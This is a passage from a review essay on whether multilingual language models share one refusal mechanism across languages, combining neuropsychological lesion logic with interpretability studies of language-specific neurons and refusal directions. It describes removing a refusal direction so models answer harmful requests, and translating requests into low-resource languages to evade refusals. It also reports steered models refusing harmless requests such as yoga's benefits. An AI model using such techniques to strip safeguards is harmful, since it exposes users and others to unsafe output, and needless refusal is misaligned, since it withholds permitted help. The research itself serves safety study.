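| Refusal fails in a weak language | The model has not understood the request well enough | That language's safety components are weak or missing | The core works, but a route into or out of it does not |

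The shared-core hypothesis fits almost any single result, because its predictions depend on which part of the model a change affects, so only a combination of results can support it. Removing some components should reduce refusal in every language, removing others should reduce it in only one, and activating the core directly should restore refusal in a language where it is weak even though the model understands the language.

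If languages share safety components, English safety training would also protect Yoruba speakers, but retraining an open model in English to refuse less would also weaken its refusals in Yoruba. If each language has separate components, the damage would be limited to English, but every language without its own safety training would lack protection, and users could translate their requests into one of those languages to avoid refusals.

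Suppose that each of 100 languages has a 2% chance of a serious safety gap. With separate systems, the gaps might be roughly independent, and the probability of at least one would then be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If all the languages depend on one system and fail together, the probability is 2%, but the gap covers all 100. The expected number of unsafe languages is two in both cases. Someone worried about a determined criminal would prefer the single system, while someone worried about losing all protection at once might prefer separate ones. A shared core with its own route from each language has both weaknesses, though repairing a route should take less training than building a new safety system.

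### Why one impaired language may only be the harder one

If removing a component stops refusals in Yoruba but not in English, both languages may still use it, with Yoruba more vulnerable to its loss. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, even though walking also depends on the knee. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the component is specific to Yoruba.

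For example, suppose a shared component produces a signal of 10 for an English request and 6 for its Yoruba translation, and the model refuses whenever the signal is above 5. A lesion that weakens the component by 20% leaves signals of 8 and 4.8. The model now refuses only the English request, although the lesion weakened both signals by the same proportion.

Damage to a single system can impair some abilities more than others, which can misleadingly suggest separate systems. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, repeats his example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer a separate system for rare words from this case. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, found the same kind of effect in simulations. When he removed connections from a trained network, it first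 lost rare and irregular items, which it had also been slowest to learn. If English dominates the safety data, a single system might likewise lose refusal in other languages first when damaged.

The example with the knee-like component also contains a ceiling effect, because the English signal fell by a fifth but the refusal rate would not have changed. Comparisons are more informative when the languages have similar starting refusal rates, or when researchers measure how close the model came to refusing instead of just counting refusals.

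### What a double dissociation adds

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955 to deal with this problem. Damage to the brain's temporal lobes can impair a person's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Teuber saw that sight might simply be more vulnerable to such damage, so he looked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but not with sight.

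Davies illustrates the method with two memory patients. After surgery on his temporal lobes, H.M. could still repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. K.F., who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory at the time, that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, could explain H.M. but not K.F.

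K.F.'s case mattered so much because the dissociation ran in the unexpected direction. The cognitive scientist Chater similarly notes that a single dissociation can be hard for some models of reading to explain. For refusal, the telling result would be a lesion that stops refusals in English but spares them in a language the model handles less well. Difficulty could hardly explain that result, since refusing should be harder in the weaker language.

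Shallice showed that even two opposite dissociations can come from one system. Consider these invented refusal rates after a mild and a severe lesion.

| Lesion | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 70% |
| Severe | 20% | 40% |

English does better than Korean after the mild lesion and worse after the severe one, but both languages do worse after the severe lesion than after the mild one. A single system could produce this pattern if English held up under moderate damage and then dropped sharply, while Korean declined steadily. Shallice's stricter test also compares the lesions within each language. If one lesion left 90% in English and 20% in Korean, and another left 25% in English and 80% in Korean, no single resource could explain the results, provided that losing more of it never improves performance.

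As Davies points out, two shared components could still explain a double dissociation. Both languages might use both components, with English depending more on one and Korean more on the other. It therefore supports separate systems only if they explain it better than the alternatives do.

### How Plaut produced one without separate modules

The psychologist David Plaut demonstrated the problem in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using a network that read words aloud. He wanted to explain patients with opposite reading problems. According to Bullinaria, one patient could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 13% and 67%. An obvious explanation would be separate systems for abstract and concrete words.

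Plaut's network had no separate systems for concrete and abstract words. It had learned to go from the spelling of 40 words to their meanings, and then to their pronunciations. A group of "clean-up" units helped turn an approximate meaning into the exact one. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from this clean-up, while abstract words depended more on the connections from spelling. Although the network used both parts for both kinds of word, removing connections from spelling mainly impaired abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete ones.

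Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two damaged parts modules, since they contribute differently. That seems fair for the average results, but Malharin and colleagues report that random damage to either part of Plaut's network could produce either deficit. In their own simpler network, damage to the connections from spelling usually impaired abstract words more, but some damaged copies showed the opposite. They counted any copy that did worse on one kind of word than the other, a much looser test than Shallice's. Bullinaria also warns that in small networks, losing a few influential units can produce convincing double dissociations by chance.

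One lesion could impair English refusals more and another Yoruba refusals more, for the same reason as with Plaut's two kinds of word. English requests may depend more on components that respond to particular phrases, and Yoruba requests more on components for general meaning. The opposite effects would then show that the languages use shared components in different proportions.

Faults during learning can have a similar effect. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained networks with the same architecture to form English past tenses. One network, which had lost 80% of its connections before training, got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. Another, whose training examples often lacked the regular ending, got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. A model that never saw safety examples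 in Yoruba is more like the second network than like a stroke patient, because it hasn't lost a skill it once had.

Two languages could use the same neurons for refusal but depend on different patterns of activity in them, so a lack of language-specific neurons would not show that the languages share a safety system. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found a comparable pattern in small networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, ablating sets of neurons produced no double dissociation between two unrelated tasks, scoring 0.00 on their index. Ablating combinations of directions that span multiple neurons raised the score to as much as 0.47.

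### Controls and compensation

The effect of a lesion should be compared with that of random damage, since removing almost any part of a model might disturb it. Miao and colleagues identified networks of neurons associated with refusal and replaced their activity with its average on harmless prompts. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B's compliance rate in languages other than English rose from 32.5% to 82.7%. Doing the same to an equally large random set of neurons gave a rate of 32.7%.

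Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network were the extremes of a bell curve. Similarly, if researchers test hundreds of components and report those with the most lopsided effects, some will look language-specific by chance. One random lesion may not be enough to rule this out, so they need to compare the result with many random lesions and repeat the test on new requests.

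Lesions of the same size can also do very different amounts of general damage. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed 1% of the parameters they had classed as important across English, Chinese and French. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Across six models, such lesions made the models' activity 60% worse at predicting brain activity in people listening to a story. Cui and colleagues used random lesions as a control, but acknowledge that general damage could still explain part of the drop. They recommend varying the size of the lesion and comparing it with others that harm overall language ability equally, a check that studies of refusal also need.

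Ablating a component can also make it look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes this compensation as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components seem to compensate for a removed component because they were already opposing it. A later component's contribution to the model's answer is E = own + γλ, where λ is the strength of the earlier signal (1 normally, 0 when it is absent and −1 when reversed), and "own" and γ are fixed. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 normally and +1 when the earlier signal is absent, because its opposition to that signal has disappeared. In four models judging whether statements were true,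 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope γ, and 52 of those opposed the earlier signal. If such opposition is stronger in English than in Yoruba, removing a shared component could have quite different effects in the two languages.

The effects of lesions also don't simply add up. When Miao and colleagues disabled only the part of each language's refusal network that it shared with English, Qwen3-8B's compliance rate reached 91.7%, higher than when they disabled the whole network. Perhaps some of the remaining components suppressed refusal. The larger lesion may also have made more replies too incoherent to count as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B showed the more expected pattern, with a higher compliance rate when the whole network was disabled (60.3%) than when only the shared part was (52.7%).

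Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, and steering tests whether activating it is sufficient. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if another component takes over when it is removed. A component that processes Yoruba text may be necessary for refusing in Yoruba but unable to cause a refusal. The most convincing evidence for a shared core would be a component whose removal reduces refusal in several languages and whose activation restores refusal in all of them, including languages where requests normally fail to activate the component.

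### Where the comparison with brains fails

Researchers can choose which parts of a model to remove by their function instead of their location, but this can make the reasoning circular. If they select neurons that contribute to English refusals, it is not surprising that removing them reduces English refusals. The effect on refusals in other languages is more informative.

Researchers can also undo a lesion in a model and repeat it, but they can't repeat a patient's stroke. Malharin and colleagues, for example, made ten copies of each of ten trained networks and damaged each copy separately. Researchers can also measure a model's refusals before the lesion, whereas they can almost never measure a patient's language before a stroke.

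Brains often recover without treatment, but a model with fixed weights changes only when someone trains it. Parallel and differential recovery therefore have a direct counterpart in an ablated model only if someone retrains it. Retraining is also not much like healing. Bullinaria notes that damaged networks can relearn quickly, but the result may depend on which examples they receive. Neuropsychologists also usually assume that brain damage removes components without adding new ones. Training that weakens a model's refusals can both remove and add components, so it isn't a lesion in their sense.

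Even a close match between a language model and stroke patients may be misleading. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) used statistical models trained on stroke patients to predict which brain lesions would correspond to a language model's errors. The paper cautions that the apparent match may come from the patient data and not from the language model's own organisation.

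Neuropsychologists can combine single cases because they assume that healthy brains share the same basic organisation. Assuming this of language models is riskier. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared features for harmful and harmless requests in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Safety signals were concentrated in the late layers of all three, but the models differed in which kind of feature peaked first. One model might therefore have a core for refusal that is shared across languages, while another has something closer to a separate system for each language.

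## How multilingual models share and separate languages

To refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, a model has to work out what the request means and then write the refusal in Yoruba. Most researchers divide this work into three stages. In the early layers, the model's activity depends heavily on the script and vocabulary of the text. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning produce similar activity whatever their language. In the late layers, activity separates by language again as the model chooses its next word. If refusal depends mainly on the middle layers, it should carry over between languages more easily than if it depends on the early or late ones.

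### Neurons that respond to one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, found early evidence for this account by looking for neurons that are active mostly in one or two languages. They ran several open models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. They then rescaled each neuron's rates to add up to 1 and computed the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few languages account for most of the activity. A neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of six other languages has an entropy of 0.75, compared with 1.95 for a neuron equally active in all seven. Tang and colleagues classed the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific, provided they were active often enough in at least one language.

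In the largest version of Llama-2, which has 80 layers, this gave about 23,000 language-specific neurons, a total determined by the 1% cutoff. The second layer had about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and each of the last four layers had more than 1,000. The similarity between translations of the same text followed roughly the opposite pattern across the layers, rising quickly, peaking and then falling. Only 836 neurons were specific to English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data.

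They then switched off each language's neurons and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to general questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives some of the results.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 2.31 |
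| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 2.76 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

Switching off the Chinese neurons did by far the most damage in Chinese. The Vietnamese neurons are a less convincing case, because switching them off lowered the French and Spanish scores by about one point each, slightly more than it lowered the Vietnamese score, perhaps because Vietnamese also uses accented Latin letters. Spanish may also be fragile in this model, since its score fell noticeably whichever language's neurons were switched off. A neuron can therefore be active mainly in one language and still matter for others. Tang and colleagues, however, found a much cleaner separation between languages when they measured how well the model predicted ordinary text.

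One example from Tang and colleagues suggests that the Chinese neurons matter more for writing Chinese than for understanding it. They asked the model, in Simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Everest. With the Chinese neurons turned off, it still wrote about standing on the summit, but in a mix of Traditional Chinese and English. They also raised the activation of the Indonesian neurons to its usual level for Indonesian, and the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%.

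### From word fragments to shared meaning

Some languages need more processing before a model can do much with their meaning. A tokenizer usually keeps a common English word whole but often breaks an Arabic word into small pieces. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They found that layers as late as the third were still largely joining the pieces of Arabic words, even though the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages.

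Harrasse and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, to study the later layers. These transcoders split each layer's computation into features and let researchers trace how features in one layer influence those in later layers. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. In their 12-layer models, features were shared most evenly in the middle layers, while the early and late layers had more features that favoured particular languages. The pattern was similar whether English made up 90% of the training text or 20%.

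Shared middle layers also appeared in a model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, where sharing peaked in layers 5 and 6, so the pattern does not require English. Harrasse and colleagues call it a fundamental property of the architecture. That seems premature, because their 4-layer models did not show the pattern and they tested few kinds of model. The models they trained had fewer than 200 million parameters, although Llama-3.2-1B, which is several times larger, behaved similarly.

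In 2025, Anthropic found features shared across languages in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers had the model complete the same sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language. The researchers then replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, the model gave the opposite of "hot". When they replaced the early features for language, it gave the same answer in a different language.

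Because these were interventions, they show that the model can use the shared features for all three languages. But the synonym features worked only at several times their normal strength, which suggests the researchers found only part of the mechanism. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified circuits.

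Anthropic also ran a broader test on paragraphs about many subjects and their translations. For each pair of languages, it divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either (the Jaccard overlap). Overlap was low at both ends of the network and higher in the middle. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share a script. If overlap keeps rising with model size, today's strongest models may share more features between languages than the small open models that most researchers study.

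Languages may share model components for grammar as well as for the meanings of individual words. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models of English and Chinese use the same circuit for a grammatical process that works the same way in both languages.

### Returning to the output language

A model may have information about which language to write in long before it favours any words of that language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another, to change the language and the concept independently. The network resolved the language before the concept.

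*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked the layers at which the words themselves appear. With English as the source and Russian as the target, the probability of Cyrillic characters stayed between 5% and 10% up to layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. The probability of Chinese characters also started to rise at layer 24. When the target was Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, Latin letters became more likely from layer 16. English function words such as "the" became more likely at about the same time, reaching 47% at layer 22 before nearly disappearing, so the early rise in Latin letters seemed to reflect English rather than Norwegian.

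Harrasse and colleagues tested the late stage by changing features they found in the last layers that are active on a large share of all tokens in one language. Turning off one language's features and adding another's made the right word in the new language much more likely, although the model usually needed further changes to predict it perfectly. When they trained their model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its late layers changed the most. A model's weakness in a language can therefore come partly from how it produces output, even when its middle layers represent the meaning well.

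Models sometimes switch languages partway through an answer without being told to. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* attributes this to an interaction between two processes, one that maintains the intended language and one that represents meaning, and identifies small groups of neurons that help maintain the language. The stroke patient S.J. similarly kept switching into the wrong language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* found safety signals concentrated in the late layers, where languages are separating again, which makes these layers important for refusal.

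### Whether the middle layers work in English

Researchers agree more about whether languages share a model's middle layers than about what those layers represent. One view is that the model in effect translates its input into English, works out an answer in English and translates it back. Another is that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language but are closest to English.

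The dispute began with the logit lens, a method of reading a model's intermediate states as words. To predict the next token, a model normally multiplies the last layer's state h by an output matrix U and converts the results to probabilities, written softmax(Uh). The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used this method on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. They gave it simple tasks with one correct answer, such as translating the French word *fleur* into Chinese. In the 80-layer version, layers 1 to 40 favoured no particular answer, layers 41 to 70 favoured the English word "flower", and the last ten favoured the correct Chinese character.

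Wendler and colleagues nevertheless doubted that the model was literally translating into English. They measured how closely its internal states aligned with the directions that determine the next word. On a scale where a typical word's own direction scores 100%, the states scored only about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. Most of what the middle layers represented therefore had little to do with choosing the next word in any language. Wendler and colleagues concluded that these layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model was trained on so much English.

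Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that English plays a more central role. They had four larger models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. It often did for nouns and verbs, but rarely for grammatical words in two of the models. The Mandarin results are the easiest to interpret, because English and Mandarin have no words with the same spelling. English equivalents appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages.

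Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards particular topics. Directions computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They reason that directions from every language should work about equally well if the middle of the model were language-neutral. But English could give the best directions even if the underlying concept were neutral, because English examples may give a cleaner estimate of a topic in a model that handles English best.

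The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared it with a method that identifies the language whose typical activity a state most resembles. On the same states, the logit lens gave more weight to English, while the other method gave more weight to the languages in use. The gap was especially large for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. The most multilingual model, Apertus, showed little English by either method. A state can resemble French activity and still produce an English word through the lens, so neither method directly shows which language a model is using internally.

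Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, also challenge the idea that the middle layers are language-neutral. They gave Llama-3.2-1B parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and computed the average activity for each language. Even in layer 8 of 16, the activity for at least 98% of sentences was closer to their own language's average than to the others'. This rules out a middle stage with no trace of language, but not shared meaning, because a state can contain both. The result also does not show that the middle layers use the information about language, which may be present only because it is used in later layers to select the right words.

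Results from models with different training make it less plausible that models literally translate into English. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports that in a version of Llama adapted to Chinese, Chinese became the main internal language for every language tested. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that a model trained to reason in Japanese favoured Japanese words from the early layers, although the paper cautions that the logit lens gives suggestive rather than causal evidence. The middle layers thus seem to favour whichever language dominated training.

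*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes models as locally monolingual, meaning that they process a question internally in the language it was asked in. In its tests, GPT and Gemini always answered questions better in the original language than in English translation. This is some evidence against the idea that English is always the best language for a model to work in. It is weaker evidence about the middle layers, because a translated question may lose details, especially names and local terms.

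On balance, the evidence favours shared concepts that lie closest to the dominant language. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) attributes the same conclusion to patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues. Literal translation does not easily explain Harrasse and colleagues' model without English, or the features that Anthropic found in use across three languages. English still has a special place in English-dominated models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages. If refusal works the same way, English safety training can affect other languages without the model translating them, but it may help less with requests whose representations lie further from English.

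### Lesions to shared and language-specific weights

Cui and colleagues, whose lesions of Qwen2.5-7B were an earlier example of general damage, studied whether shared or language-specific weights matter more for a model's resemblance to the human brain. They used two sizes each of Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. All six were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

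To find the important weights, Cui and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on novels in English, Chinese and French. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the sum of the sizes of its gradients during training, |θ| × Σ|∂L/∂θ|. A gradient measures how much a small change in the weight affects the model's prediction error. The weights with the highest total scores across the three languages formed the shared core. To find French-specific weights, they ranked every weight within each language and subtracted the higher of its English and Chinese ranks from its French rank. A weight at the 95th percentile for French, the 60th for English and the 40th for Chinese scores 35 points. They set the top 1% of weights on each measure to zero in separate copies of the model.

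The method for finding the core may label some weights "shared" when they mainly matter for one language, because a weight that scores 10 in French and 0 in the other two languages has a higher total than one that scores 3 in all three. Cui and colleagues treat the labels as operational and do not assume that each weight belongs to only one group.

The brain data came from 112 people (49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and 28 French speakers) who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language for about 100 minutes in an fMRI scanner. For each person, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict activity at each point in the brain from the language model's last layer. They tested the predictions on held-out parts of the recording, then repeated the process with the lesioned models.

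Removing the shared core reduced the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%, which is the 60% drop mentioned earlier. A correlation of 0.10, for instance, would fall to about 0.04. The largest losses were in brain areas that usually respond to language. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the core also made the three languages much harder to tell apart. A standard measure of how well their activity separated into groups fell from 0.43 to 0.06.

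Language-specific lesions had smaller effects. They worsened predictions most for native speakers of the matching language, and activity for the three languages remained separate. English and French lesions each affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers. By contrast, in Kuzmina and colleagues' meta-analysis of stroke patients, similarity between languages had no detectable effect. But three languages are too few to establish an effect of similarity, and the French recordings came from a different scanner.

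Cui and colleagues interpret these results as evidence for a shared system with smaller language-specific parts, much like Paradis's view of the bilingual brain. The language-specific results are more persuasive, because general damage cannot easily explain why each lesion mostly affected predictions for listeners of the matching language. Only the shared lesion raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity into the millions, and a model that can barely predict text would be expected to predict brain activity badly too.

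This experiment cannot show whether refusal relies on components shared across languages. A lesion that destroys language ability would stop a model from both refusing and answering questions. The models were also trained on novels and had no refusal training. The listeners heard only their native language, so the study doesn't test whether a bilingual person's two languages rely on the same brain tissue.

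### Facts that a model has but fails to reach

*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to failed refusals. It studies factual questions that take more than one step, such as naming the capital of the country of which the actress Anna Faris is a citizen. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian. The model either lacked the necessary facts in Italian or had them and failed to use them.

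Sun and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed to the correct answer. Many of the important neurons were the same across languages, including some that represented the United States whether the question was in English, Chinese or Arabic. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were also the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Anna Faris example, a head that drew on the neurons for America in English drew on those for Canada in Italian. When the researchers boosted the neurons for America and suppressed those for Canada, the model answered "Washington" in Italian.

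Removing the 50 most important neurons or the 40 most important heads brought accuracy close to zero, whereas removing random ones had little effect. In a reverse test, disabling the whole model and then restoring only 500 of the identified neurons, about 0.2% of the total, brought accuracy back to more than 60%.

For questions like this one, the fault seems to be in access to knowledge, as it was for A.D., who on some days could translate into a language she couldn't otherwise speak. A safety system with the same fault would fit the shared-core design, with attention as the faulty route. Sun and colleagues did not test refusal, so their study makes this explanation plausible but does not directly support it.

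Their conclusion that the model isn't missing knowledge is also too general. They traced failures on questions the model could answer in English, so it must have had the facts in some form. On their full test set, it answered only 23% of questions correctly even in English. Many of the remaining errors may well come from facts it never learned.

If faulty attention is the problem, training a few heads should help several languages at once. Sun and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 Japanese examples and tested it in eight languages. The table shows its accuracy after they trained different parts of it.

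| Part trained | English | Japanese | Arabic | Italian | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| All weights | 12.3% | 22.4% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 15.2% |
| 100 least important heads | 26.7% | 17.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | 17.6% |
| 40 most important heads | 27.4% | 20.3% | 13.6% | 22.1% | 18.6% |

Training the 40 most important heads improved every language, but training the 100 least important ones produced about two thirds of that average gain. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than repairing the heads Sun and colleagues identified. Perhaps training any small set of heads teaches the model the format of the questions. The Japanese scores fit Sun and colleagues' explanation better, since they rose ten points after training the most important heads and seven after training the least important ones.

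Training the same 40 heads on other languages provides further evidence for a shared mechanism. Arabic examples improved accuracy by 5.6 points in Vietnamese but only 3.7 in Arabic. Accuracy in Hebrew improved by 2.4 points with Chinese examples and 1.2 with Hebrew ones. Training all the weights on Japanese cut the model's score on a broad English knowledge test from 74.7% to 6.1%, while training only the 40 heads left it at 74.1%.

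## Whether one refusal direction serves every language

Sun and colleagues found that a model can use the same neurons and attention heads for a fact in several languages and still fail to retrieve that fact in one of them. To test whether refusal works similarly, researchers have mostly taken the refusal direction first identified with English prompts and checked whether removing it also stops refusals in other languages.

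### The refusal direction in English

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream just before the reply, separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless). If the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands, averages of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones would give r = (4, 0). Each layer gives a different r, so they compared the candidates on further prompts and kept the one that affected refusal most while changing little else in the model's behaviour.

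The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers, but barely changed their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests too. For instance, Gemma 7B declined to list yoga's health benefits on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This fits Arditi and colleagues' caution that the direction may represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

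Models also seem to have more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a request that treats the model as human. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. After the direction for harmful requests was removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts unrelated to safety. The direction Arditi's team found is therefore probably specific to harmful requests, which the multilingual studies also test.

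### Removing and adding it in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues repeated these experiments in 14 languages, using the same 572 harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B nearly always refused in English but mostly answered in Yoruba. Removing the direction computed from English prompts raised compliance substantially in every language, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of the requests in Yoruba, and removing the direction raised that rate to 87%.

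Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred widely. The transfer therefore doesn't seem to depend on English's large share of the models' training data. If each language had its own refusal system, it would be hard to explain why a direction computed from Thai prompts stops refusals in German.

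General damage to the model doesn't explain the result, at least in English. Removing the English direction from Llama-3.1-8B cut its refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. For comparison, Wang and colleagues removed two other directions, computed the same way but at other places in the model. Removing these lowered the knowledge score slightly more but left refusal at 100% and 55%.

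The finding also extends to masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing one token after another. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), directions from English reduced refusals in Chinese, and vice versa.

Removing the refusal direction doesn't always weaken refusal so evenly across languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested two Llama models from which other developers had removed the direction, using 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to an average of 59% of requests, compared with 10% for the ordinary version. The share rose from 0.6% to 74.7% in English and from 2.3% to 79.0% in Polish, but only from 0.7% to 26.2% in German. German is closely related to English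 and has plenty of training text, so neither distance from English nor a lack of data can explain the difference. Perhaps the model stopped refusing in German but gave vague answers, which this measure would not count as harmful.

The 70-billion-parameter model showed a larger average rise, from 3% to 68%, but that figure may be inflated. The test requests come from a dataset for which Krasnodębska and colleagues had used the same modified model to write the unsafe example answers. They kept only requests for which at least one automatic judge called the model's answer unsafe.

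Adding the direction should reduce compliance, and it mostly did. The English direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's compliance to 0% in most of the languages Wang and colleagues tested, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. German and Thai directions had similar effects.

Adding a direction gives weaker evidence than removing one, because adding it strongly enough may make a model refuse everything. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their 11 directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts alike. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) reports the same problem after adding an English direction to Llama-3-8B. The model refused many more harmful requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language, but it also refused at least 98% of harmless ones. Mistral-7B did better in Igala, where refusals of harmful requests rose by 75 percentage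 points and the model refused only 6% of harmless ones. But in a sample of replies that Faruna read, most of the smaller models' apparent refusals were statements that they were unsure of the language.

In Arabic, the English direction mostly made the models refuse less, which would be an important exception if it held up. But some of Faruna's figures can't be right. Faruna reports that Llama-3-8B's refusal rate in Igbo started at 30% and rose by 80 points, which would make 110%. Faruna also reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused only 11% of harmful requests in Arabic before any intervention, whereas Wang and colleagues found about 84%. The two studies used different requests, but a gap that large suggests that at least one of them miscounted refusals in Arabic.

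### Parallel directions and weak separation

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each language separately and found that the directions were nearly parallel. They attribute the transfer to this similarity, because removing the English direction also removed much of the Thai one. But even if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing one leaves √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44%, of the other's length. Refusal could still collapse if the remainder is too weak to trigger it or is unrelated to refusal.

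Parallel directions don't explain why models comply so often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is the average distance to prompts of the same kind, b is the average distance to prompts of the other kind, and the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A prompt with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. An average score near 1 means the two groups are distinct, and one near 0 means they overlap. The table compares separation with compliance before any intervention.

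| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: separation | Compliance | Gemma-2-9B: separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.389 | 9.6% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
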